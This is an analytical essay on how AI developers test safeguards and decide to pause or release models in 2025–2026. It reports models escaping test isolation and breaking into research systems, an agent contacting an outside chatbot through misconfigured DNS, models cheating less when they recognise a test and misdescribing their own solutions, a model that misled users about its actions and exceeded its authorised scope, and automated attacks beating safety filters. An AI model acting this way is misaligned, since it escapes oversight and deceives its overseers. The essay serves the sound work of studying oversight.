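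Anthropic tested filters meant to stop its models from revealing their hidden reasoning against both a fixed set of attacks and an automated tester that adapted to the filters. According to *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), an account by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, successive versions of the filters cut the share of missed attacks in the fixed set from 31.5% to 0.4%, but the adaptive tester needed only about three times as many requests as before to succeed. The two results can't be compared exactly, because one is a failure rate and the other is an amount of effort. Still, a developer that looked only at the fixed set would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

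In real traffic, the success rate of attempts to extract the reasoning fell from 18.6% to 8.1% on one model and from 33.8% to zero on another. Anthropic had changed other protections too, so it does not attribute all of the improvement to this work.

Researchers in adversarial robustness, the study of how well AI systems withstand deliberate attack, have many times seen a defence pass its inventors' tests against existing attacks and then fail against an attack designed for it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the inventors of most had reported almost no successful attacks.

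Defences in commercial use have also failed this way. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, developed an automated attack that defeated Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters on what users ask and what models answer. People had previously spent over 3,700 hours attacking the filters and had fully succeeded only once, but that record did not prove that the filters would rarely fail against the next attacker.

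A pass also applies only to the version the developer tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI adjusted how readily two new models refuse high-risk requests after tests showed that their resistance to jailbreaks had worsened. Such a change can weaken something that passed earlier, so a developer that retests only what it repaired may miss a new fault.

### Comparing human and automated testers

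In October 2026 Anthropic reported how its new automated red-teaming system compared with its bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find flaws. The bounties ran between April and September and covered filters against biological weapons. Anthropic gave the automated system the same eight questions and tested it on three generations of the filters, for 24 pairs of question and filter. For each pair, it compared the system's best result with the best human submission.

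The system won 23 times and tied once. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. 智东西 reports that in one bounty, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a serious way past the filters on only one of the eight questions, and weaker ones on three others. Much of that result reflected the limits of the human attackers, though a developer could reasonably have taken it as good news about its filters.

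Anthropic built the system, judged the results, and had set a goal of beating its bounties by January 2027, so an independent repetition would be useful. The 24 pairs also share eight questions, so they are not 24 separate pieces of evidence. When Anthropic had Claude sort samples of the attacks into 54 types, 30 were found by both people and the system, 18 only by people, and 6 only by the system. The types that only people found scored lower on average, but a developer that dropped its bounties would still have missed a third of the types.

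The system's advantage also depended on using a version of Claude without safeguards, which an outsider wouldn't have. When Anthropic turned the safeguards on, they blocked 97% of the system's sessions. But real attackers have months, and their tools will improve. Anthropic accepts that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". An outcome-based commitment that covers the whole time a model is in use requires something close to that assurance, so a pass on launch day isn't enough to show that the commitment will be met.

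### Models that recognise a test

Language models can recognise when they are being tested, as Volkswagen's cars did. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its results will not apply to ordinary use, however many times the developer repeats the test.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that the ability to detect evaluations grows with each generation of models. More capable models notice obstacles that look planted or inconsistencies in simulated tools. A model may therefore recognize a test that its predecessor took to be real, so a developer can't assume that an old test still measures what it used to.

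The latest system cards, the documents in which developers describe their tests of a new model, report the same trend. OpenAI observed more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internal states during simulated conversations and scored each conversation from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that it could connect the model's belief that it was in a test to a concrete choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives the shares that scored this high:

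| Model | Conversations scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema complains that the system card offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. That matters more for a claimed pass than the percentages do. If the model made different choices in 43% of conversations but they were no safer, the result might stand. If they were all safer, the result could be badly wrong.

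A small experiment suggests how much a test can understate cheating when a model recognises it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports results from an environment that tempted Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, to cheat. Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment measured behaviour. The previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and these figures come from a single environment. If a developer had set a limit of 10%, Fable 5.2 would pass when it recognised the test, but cheat more than three times as often as the limit allows when it did not. Repeating the test would make the developer more confident in the 7% figure without revealing the higher rate.

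A test can also understate how well a model behaves in real use. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real work with OpenAI's coding tool. Infobae reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models' reasoning often identified the situation as a test, but in many cases it misidentified the purpose. The models succeeded 61% of the time when their reasoning correctly identified the test as being about respecting warnings, and 23% of the time when it identified the aim as resisting malicious instructions. The researchers caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately. Still, if a developer changed such a model and its score rose, the change might only have made the model better at identifying the test's purpose.

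Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment in which ten mostly older models followed rules more often, by about 5 to 50 percentage points, when told that someone might monitor their answers. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues' finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test.

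Counting such remarks also misses models that recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal signals that distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models it examined. But the measurements are unreliable. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that the ranking of models can change depending on which model wrote the ordinary conversations used for comparison.

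Evaluation awareness probably weakens passes on misalignment tests more than passes on misuse tests. If a red team gets dangerous instructions out of a model, the safeguards have failed, whether or not the model recognized the test. But misalignment tests usually require evaluators to infer how a model would behave when nobody is testing it. In one case, an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because its outputs so often stated that it was being tested. The developer was left without a result, but a pass would have overstated the evidence.

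Repeated fixing and retesting can make a pass less trustworthy. If a developer trains a model until it stops misbehaving in a test, the model may learn to behave well or to recognise the test, and either would improve its score. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across peralice's set of tempting environments, against about 30% for Opus 5.5, but it still cheated on a more ordinary programming task with flawed scoring. One would expect this if some of the improvement were specific to tests, although one task can't establish that.

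### How to make a pass more reliable

A developer can hold out a set of attacks that the engineers fixing the safeguards never see, and use it only once, after the last fix. This prevents the engineers from fitting their fixes to the test, but the developer has to do the work of building a new set whenever the safeguards fail. Held-out attacks also miss weaknesses that their writers didn't think of, and a model may recognise them as a test just as easily as the old ones.

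To limit the effect of luck, a developer can set an error budget, a maximum chance of a wrong pass across all rounds together. With a budget of 5% and ten planned rounds, each round gets 0.5%, which requires 952 attempts without a failure instead of 538. A developer that doesn't know how many rounds it will need can spend half of its remaining budget each time:

| Round | Allowed chance of a wrong pass | Attempts without a failure needed |
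|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 663 |
| 2 | 1.25% | 787 |
| 3 | 0.625% | 911 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 1,782 |

The total chance stays below 5% however many rounds there are. The tenth test is over three times as long as the original, which could cause a long delay. An error budget also doesn't correct for reused tests or evaluation awareness, because it relies on each test being fresh and realistic.

A safety margin that grows with the number of rounds can allow for some of what the error budget leaves out. For example, the imaginary developer could lower the highest estimate it accepts by a tenth after each failed round, from 0.5% at the start to about 0.17% after ten failures. Nobody has evidence that a tenth is the right amount. The rule would also penalise a developer for finding and repairing faults, and would encourage it to test fixes informally before the counted rounds begin. It works only if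 the developer has to log every test.

Independent testers bring different ideas and have less reason to stop testing once the results look good. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that sustained work with the US and UK governments' testing institutes uncovered more complex flaws than single evaluations did. The institutes had unusual access, including to the filters' internal scores. Such work takes time and requires a company to reveal a lot about its defences. Developers still do much testing in-house, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

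If a developer can choose among outside testers after seeing their results, this creates another form of the stopping bias. Gray Swan, a testing startup that pays for its own public assessments, found that Opus 5.5 exploited flaws in the scoring 4.1% of the time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. In peralice's environments, the corresponding figure was about 30%. The tasks differ, so both figures may be right, but a company with a limit of 5% could pass or fail depending on which it cited. Anthropic has accepted a partial check on such choices. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in the company's governance, has had the power to request external reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

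A stricter rule is not to count an improvement that nobody can explain. Before retesting, engineers would write down which attacks a fix should stop and why. If other failures also disappeared, the developer would assume luck or a flaw in the test until it found a better explanation. For example, peralice at first thought that Fable 5.2's very low rate of cheating might mean Anthropic had solved the problem. A closer look showed that in some runs the model had misdescribed its own solutions, which made the cheating harder to spot. But developers often don't know why a change in training works, so under this rule they would reject some real improvements.

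All of these remedies require the developer to set the pass mark before it sees the result. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agrees with Anthropic's conclusion from biological tests that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the next threshold, but wants to know what higher score would have crossed it. If nobody decides that beforehand, a company can pass by moving the mark, even without a lucky test result.

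### Do fixed steps avoid the problem?

These weaknesses favour a procedure-based commitment in one respect. A developer that promises to run one test and publish the result, whatever it is, has no reason to keep retesting until it gets a lucky pass, so its estimate is free of stopping bias. But the promise doesn't require it to act on the estimate.

Suppose a developer makes ten fixes that don't help, with fresh tests each time. If the safeguards fail exactly 1 time in 180, a developer with an outcome-based commitment has a 40% chance of wrongly releasing the model, while one that promised only to carry out the tests would release it every time. If the safeguards fail 1 time in 20, the first developer would almost never release the model, but the second still always would. A checklist that consists only of installing a filter and training the model to refuse can't produce biased measurements,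 because it doesn't measure the risk.

Some checklists include a pass mark, such as xAI's limit on answers to restricted questions, and a developer can retrain a model until it meets one. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warned in a November 2026 paper that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not show how models behave in real situations. A developer that repeatedly fixed its model to pass such tests could meet the limit while leaving longer conversations as dangerous as before.

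The best argument for the checklist is that a company using it claims less. If a company announces that the yearly risk is below 0.5%, customers and officials may relax their own precautions, but few would do so if it said it had completed four steps. A false pass can therefore do harm that an accurate list of steps would not. This is a good reason to attach procedural rules, such as a log of every test and a fixed error budget, to an outcome-based commitment. An auditor could use the log to find out that a developer ran eleven tests and published one.

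## How did developers decide to proceed or hold back in 2025 and 2026?

In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided several times to pause training, withhold a model, or release one only with stronger protections. Neither company published a numerical risk limit for any of these decisions, and each made the judgment itself. The cases differ in what the company had said beforehand and in whether it required itself to achieve a result or to follow set steps.

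| Decision | Condition stated beforehand? | Result or steps? | Evidence published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, May 2025 | Yes | Both: fixed measures and a red-teaming result | Test results and a report on the protections |
| OpenAI pauses work on Astra, then releases it, August–September 2026 | In part: its framework named the threshold but had no standard for safeguards | Mostly steps, plus "stronger evidence" of alignment | A description of the new controls, and a system card |
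| OpenAI halts training, 20 September–1 October 2026 | Only that it would have to be confident in added safeguards | Steps: find the fault and add barriers | A timeline and the cause |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | No published limit | A result, compared with the previous model | A description in words |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November 2026–January 2027 | A "higher standard", without a definition | A minimum wait, then a result | A description of the work under way |

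### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its ASL-3 protections to a model for the first time. It could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had reached the CBRN weapons threshold, though it had not concluded that the model had. Anthropic could still rule this out for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, so Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2.

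Developers can reach different decisions from the same evidence, depending on whether they require proof of danger or have to rule it out. Suppose a developer wants stronger protections on any model that makes novices at least twice as likely to succeed at a laboratory task. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the estimated effect was 1.4 times, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could easily be below 2, but it could also be above it, so a developer that acts only on proof of danger would add no protections, while one that has to rule the danger out would add them.

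The rule also gives the developer a reason to run better tests, because it must add protections unless the tests rule the danger out. A small, noisy trial rarely does so, which leaves the developer paying for protections and annoying customers whose legitimate biology questions the filters block. If protections were required only after someone proved the model dangerous, such a trial would work in the developer's favour. Making the trial four times as large would roughly halve the uncertainty. If the estimate stayed at 1.4, the range would shrink to about 1.0 to 1.9, and the developer could release the model without the extra protections.

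A company can fairly easily accept a rule that requires it to add a filter unless it has ruled out a danger. If the rule instead required it to stop development, its staff would be under much more pressure to decide that they had ruled the danger out.

The rule covers only whether a model needs stronger protections. For those protections to count as good enough, Anthropic had to meet the red-teaming result in its ASL-3 standard, and Anthropic itself judged whether it had. It later found that its filters had not covered contractors, which shows that such a judgement can be wrong about part of a model's use.

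### Astra: several pauses with different conditions

In July 2026, models in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's research systems, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have Critical cyber capability. Like Anthropic with Opus 4, OpenAI acted because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

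OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes three pauses. Right after the July incident, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then reviewed this work item by item, and each item could resume only under new controls. Work on Astra had to meet the strictest security standard, and a significant amount of it was still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first.

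OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while engineers strengthened the research environments, attacked them to look for weaknesses, and extended monitoring. It delayed its largest planned training run for longer, until 28 August, to train and test smaller models first and gather more evidence of alignment.

The condition for resuming individual pieces of work was the most testable. OpenAI wanted network controls under which no single breach could give a model unauthorised access to the internet or to other internal networks. An engineer can check this by disabling one barrier and trying to gain such access. The condition requires a result rather than set steps, although meeting it doesn't establish how likely two barriers are to fail together.

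OpenAI described the work it did during the two-week pause but did not specify a result that the work had to achieve. For the largest run, it required "stronger evidence of aligned behavior" without saying how strong that evidence had to be. When the run started ten days after this announcement, outsiders could not tell whether the evidence had met a standard set in advance or whether OpenAI had waited as long as it was willing to.

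The company did publish one precise rule for future incidents. If its monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule thus requires a justification for continuing, as Anthropic's rule did for releasing a model without protections. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

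OpenAI had placed Astra at the Critical level by the time it began releasing the model on 3 September. It gave only a small group of users access to the full cyber capabilities, and the public version refuses advanced requests. Under the framework's "sufficiently minimize" rule, OpenAI decided for itself whether its safeguards were good enough.

Limiting who can use a model's cyber skills is a sensible response to misuse, but it does much less to prevent what happened in July, when models did damage during a test without any malicious user. OpenAI relied on isolation, monitoring and alignment training to address that danger. An estimate of Astra's residual risk would have to cover both dangers, and strong evidence about customers' misuse could not make up for weak evidence about the model's own behaviour.

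### The September halt

OpenAI's new research controls failed within weeks. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese account of OpenAI's later disclosures, reports that on 20 September an agent working on a training task that involved searching for information sent a question to an outside chatbot. The question went out through DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, which OpenAI had misconfigured.

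The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began checking it three minutes later. Staff stopped the task two and a half hours after that. This is longer than the 30 minutes the August rule allows for the most serious alerts, though OpenAI may not have put this alert in that category.

OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, a figure also reported in IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It had said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards. During the halt, it investigated the cause and added blocks in two independent layers. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

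Finding and repairing a fault are steps that someone with access could confirm OpenAI completed. Showing that no similar fault remains is harder. OpenAI had already strengthened its research environments and tested them with attacks during the August pause, and an agent still found a way out about a month later. Adding independent layers of protection helps. If two layers each fail once in 100 attempts, for unrelated reasons, both fail together only once in 10,000. But a single configuration error that affected both layers would remove most of that benefit.

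*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks over the summer, after its own models took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

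Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Nolan that these pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable and verifiable rules, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". The pauses support his criticism, because both companies acted after something had gone wrong, and neither had already published a rule that an escape of this kind would require a pause of a set length or a specific test before work resumed.

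### Is "no worse than the last model" a risk threshold?

Later in September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview quoted by thezvi, that the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas. It was more deceptive, not always telling users the truth about what it had and hadn't done. It was also worse at staying within its authorised scope. It pushed ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

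OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no limit on either behaviour, so the company was not applying a published threshold when it cancelled the model. Sam Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business and said the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further. The cancellation did not stop the rest of the model family, and OpenAI's *Safety* page lists a system card for GPT-6.1 Terra, dated 26 October.

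A company can quickly apply a rule that a new model must be no worse than the last one, using the same tests on both and without having to agree on an acceptable level of risk. In this case, such a comparison helped to stop a release less than a month after the previous model came out. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* describes how OpenAI uses fixed tests to compare generations of models and catch behaviour that has got worse.

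But the rule compares a new model's risk with the previous model's, not with a set threshold. An equally risky successor to GPT-6 Astra would therefore pass even if GPT-6 Astra was already far too risky, and a slightly riskier one would fail even if it was still safe enough.

Risk can also grow while the test score stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model exceeds its authority in 1 of every 10,000 tasks. If customers give it a million tasks a day, there will be 100 incidents a day. If its successor has the same rate but gets three million tasks a day, there will be 300. The successor may also do more damage in each incident, because it is more capable and people trust it with more access.

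Small changes can add up as well. If a company's tests cannot detect a model that is 5% worse, ten successive releases could each be 5% worse than the last and all pass. The tenth would be about 63% worse than the original model. Comparing every new model with the original would prevent this, just as a fixed baseline prevents marginal risk from gradually increasing.

Comparisons between models also become unreliable if newer models recognise tests more often. Suppose an old model exceeds its authority in 10% of real tasks, recognises half of its tests, and behaves perfectly in those. Its measured rate is 5%. A new model exceeds its authority in 20% of real tasks but recognises 80% of its tests, so its measured rate is 4%. The new model would appear slightly better, although it exceeds its authority twice as often in real tasks. Such a comparison is therefore more convincing when it shows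 that a new model is worse, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, than when it shows no change.

A company could turn these comparisons into a threshold if it first established that one model was acceptably safe, with a safety margin, and then corrected for changes in capability, access and use. Until then, the comparisons can provide an extra reason to stop a release but are not enough to justify one.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

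On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He wrote that the company wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it had at the time (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay was not a response to an incident or to a credible concern about one. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

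The six weeks are a fixed minimum, and any extension depends on a result. In the meantime, according to Mynavi News, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and is moving more than 100 others. The company also now requires the most sensitive training to run on computing clusters with tightly restricted access. It is reviewing its training environments and pretraining data, and replacing outside software with its own where it can.

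All of these are steps. Amodei said the delay is meant to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, but his announcement does not define how secure the weights or how aligned the model must be. Anthropic may have a more exact internal standard, but unless it publishes one, outsiders would learn from a decision to start in January only that Anthropic was satisfied.

Before training a model, Anthropic could define the security standard by naming the attackers its defenses must stop, as its ASL-3 standard did. A red team could then spend a set number of weeks trying to steal a decoy file from the system that will hold the weights. It makes sense to require this before training because thieves can take weights as soon as they exist.

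Alignment is harder, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. A standard for starting training would have to concern the training methods, or the behaviour of earlier models trained with them. For example, Anthropic could require evidence that a smaller model trained with the new methods takes unauthorised actions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 realistic tasks. By the rule of three, that would take about 30,000 independent tasks with no unauthorised actions. A larger model may still behave differently, so Anthropic would have to test again during training.

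Setting a start date without defining the standard to be met is risky. By January, people and computers will be waiting, and Anthropic will naturally ask whether anything is bad enough to justify another delay. If it had written down a pass mark in November, it would instead have to ask whether it had met that mark.

Amodei also promised that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain why he thinks the company would notice if this were true. The same objection applies to the delay, because a promise to wait until safety is good enough protects people only if the company can tell when it isn't.

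### OpenAI's safety cases and staged reviews

OpenAI's September training guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, cover technical safeguards, how the company runs its training, and its investigations of misalignment. The Indian Express notes that they apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external use of a finished model. The guidelines still move safety arguments from release to an earlier stage, as the safety engineers at York had asked, but the company has already pretrained the model by the time reinforcement learning begins.

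According to OpenAI's November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. OpenAI says it may stop training or abandon a release if the evidence falls short of its standard.

During research, the model trains without an internet connection, inside several layers of isolation, and another model monitors it. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring at this stage because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Once employees start using the model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code, so alignment matters much more. Before giving employees access, OpenAI tests how easy the model is to monitor and how it behaves, partly by replaying records of real programming work. Before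 public release, it adds more safety tests and automated attacks on its safeguards. It also sends its most capable models to outside testers.

The two documents mix steps with results:

| Requirement | Kind | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Have both people and AI agents review training data | Step | How thorough the review must be |
| Hide a model's written reasoning from the systems that grade it | Step | Little |
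| Store records of agents' actions so that no one can alter them | Step | Little |
| Record dissent and get approval from senior leaders | Step | What would justify a refusal |
| Use thresholds that block a training run | Result | The thresholds |
| Attack the isolation barriers and close any gaps | Step aimed at a result | When to stop looking |
| Use a monitor that catches nearly all misaligned actions | Result | The share it must catch |
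| Stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order | Result | Little |
| Pass a safety review before the next stage | Step, with a result inside it | The standard for passing |

Steps that leave little to judgement are useful because they keep other evidence trustworthy. For example, if a grader could see a model's reasoning and penalise suspicious thoughts, the model might learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them. Hiding the reasoning from the grader makes a monitor that reads it more likely to notice a problem, though this does not show that the model is safe.

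The results often lack the number that would make them convincing. Suppose a training run includes 10,000 misaligned actions. A monitor that catches 99% of them misses 100, while one that catches 99.99% misses one. Whether 100 misses are acceptable depends on what the actions are and whether the isolation barriers would contain them. OpenAI would have to explain in the safety case why the remaining risk is acceptable, because a list of good practices doesn't do that.

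The 35-second limit is much more exact. OpenAI built a central system called Control Room, which must give permission before a research model can produce output. If Control Room fails, frontier research models stop too. The Insider adds that any research task in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety justification. OpenAI is working to reduce the 35 seconds to zero, but that would have made almost no difference in the September incident, when staff took about two and a half hours to stop the task. The monitor's new ability to order a stop itself matters more.

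thezvi welcomes the September guidelines as far better than existing practice, but doubts that they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently intelligent system even if OpenAI followed all of them. He worries about the habit of listing safeguards one by one, since a danger may fall outside the list. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempt to break the rules as an incident even if something prevents it or the model strategically gives up. That would be a valuable change, because blocked attempts are probably more common than successful ones and would give researchers more evidence about what a model is inclined to do.

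### Who signs off

OpenAI has different approvers for different decisions. The September guidelines list the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist as approvers for training runs. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company's leadership decides, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group. According to 日本時事新聞, the group also settles disagreements about whether to disclose a safety incident, and any employee can propose an incident for disclosure.

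Requiring several approvals helps only if the approvers might disagree. A head of safety may block a training run that a research lead would have allowed. But all three people on OpenAI's list are senior managers at the same company, with similar reasons to want the run to succeed. thezvi would add the board and ordinary technical staff, so that the power to stop a run isn't concentrated at one level of management.

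Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer made these decisions. High-risk cases also go to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of company plans. When Amodei announced the pretraining delay, he wrote that "we" had decided on it. He named no outside body to judge in January whether Anthropic was ready.

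Some outsiders want a larger role in these decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, argues that OpenAI's nonprofit parent must answer for how the company handled the July incident, including how quickly it resumed testing the same models after only a partial repair. The group bases its argument on safety commitments that state attorneys general obtained when OpenAI restructured. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties approve its guardrails. California has also sued OpenAI, and according to ITPro, its attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. A judge could block a training run against a company's wishes, which none of the internal bodies can do, but would have no agreed level of risk on which to base the decision.

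### What embedded evaluators can check

After Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators with employee-like access, Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI announced its four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes what each may do.

A six-person team from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI examining four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining their developers, that rigorous tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it. The third claim depends on the fourth, because finding no attempts is weak evidence if OpenAI could not have noticed one. If Apollo can test detection directly, it will provide evidence that OpenAI could not get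 from its record of internal use.

METR can set its own priorities within the reinforcement learning run it is assessing, though it had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. Transluce has six weeks to review the alignment tests, with access to documents from OpenAI's safety cases. Goodfire will work mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, which thezvi compares to contract work.

The assessors also face limits on what they can publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. These include the models most closely connected to the research risks that led to this year's pauses.

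Critics say this is much less than Altman promised. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale. She says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Employees worried about a decision may be unwilling to speak under that condition.

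OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. OpenAI has legitimate secrets to protect, and these assessments will be more informative than tests of a finished product. But three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired see the programme as a retreat from the pledge. All three had worked closely on METR's report about the July incident. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access after Altman had promised them far more.

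Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators too, though thezvi thinks neither company gives them the same access as employees. METR had earlier reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, an estimate outsiders could not have made from released products alone.

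None of the four assessments at OpenAI is meant to check whether the company follows its own safety rules. An evaluator with access to internal messages and records could find out whether leaders approved a safety justification before a training run began, whether anyone dissented, and whether staff paused an activity within 30 minutes of a serious alert. The evaluator would need only permission to see those records, not new science or agreement about acceptable risk.

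## What happens when the threshold cannot be met or a competitor does not wait?

The cost of an outcome-based commitment has no upper limit. A developer that promises four steps can budget for them, but one that promises a yearly risk below 0.5% has to keep spending or waiting until the risk is that low. Suppose the imaginary developer expects its new model to earn $2 billion a month. If better filters reduce the risk enough within two weeks, keeping the promise costs about $1 billion in sales. If nothing works for a year, it costs $24 billion, and a competitor may take the developer's customers in the meantime. Rewriting the promise would draw some criticism. A developer therefore has the strongest reason to abandon its threshold when a model is very capable and its risk is hard to reduce, which is also when everyone else most needs the developer to keep to it.

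### What Anthropic removed and what replaced it

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model only if the model was well short of the capability thresholds or had the required safeguards. This applied whatever other companies did, except that a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections.

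Anthropic dropped the general rule when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July and separates what Anthropic will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry mostly describe results. For example, if a model could help people with a basic scientific education make chemical or biological weapons, its developer should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic promises to keep its own protections for such models at least as strong as its existing ones. It expects to meet the industry standard but doesn't guarantee it.

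The rewrite also introduced two kinds of document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says these goals are not "hard commitments", but that it will try not to lower them just because it can't reach them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it completed one goal almost three months early, an automated red-teaming system that finds more than its bug bounties do.

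Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it assesses the risk that remains from each threat and explains whether the benefits justify it. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to delay a model that lacked the required safeguards, even if the model was very useful. Now a large enough benefit can justify a larger risk, and Anthropic estimates both.

Most of Anthropic's remaining binding commitments are procedural. It must publish the reports, explain any redactions, and show the unredacted text to at least 200 employees. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether it has kept its main procedural commitments. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so Anthropic could pass every time even if the risk from its models rose.

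### When Anthropic still promises to delay

The policy's remaining promises to hold back are in Appendix A. They depend on what competitors are doing and mostly concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and development (R&D).

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
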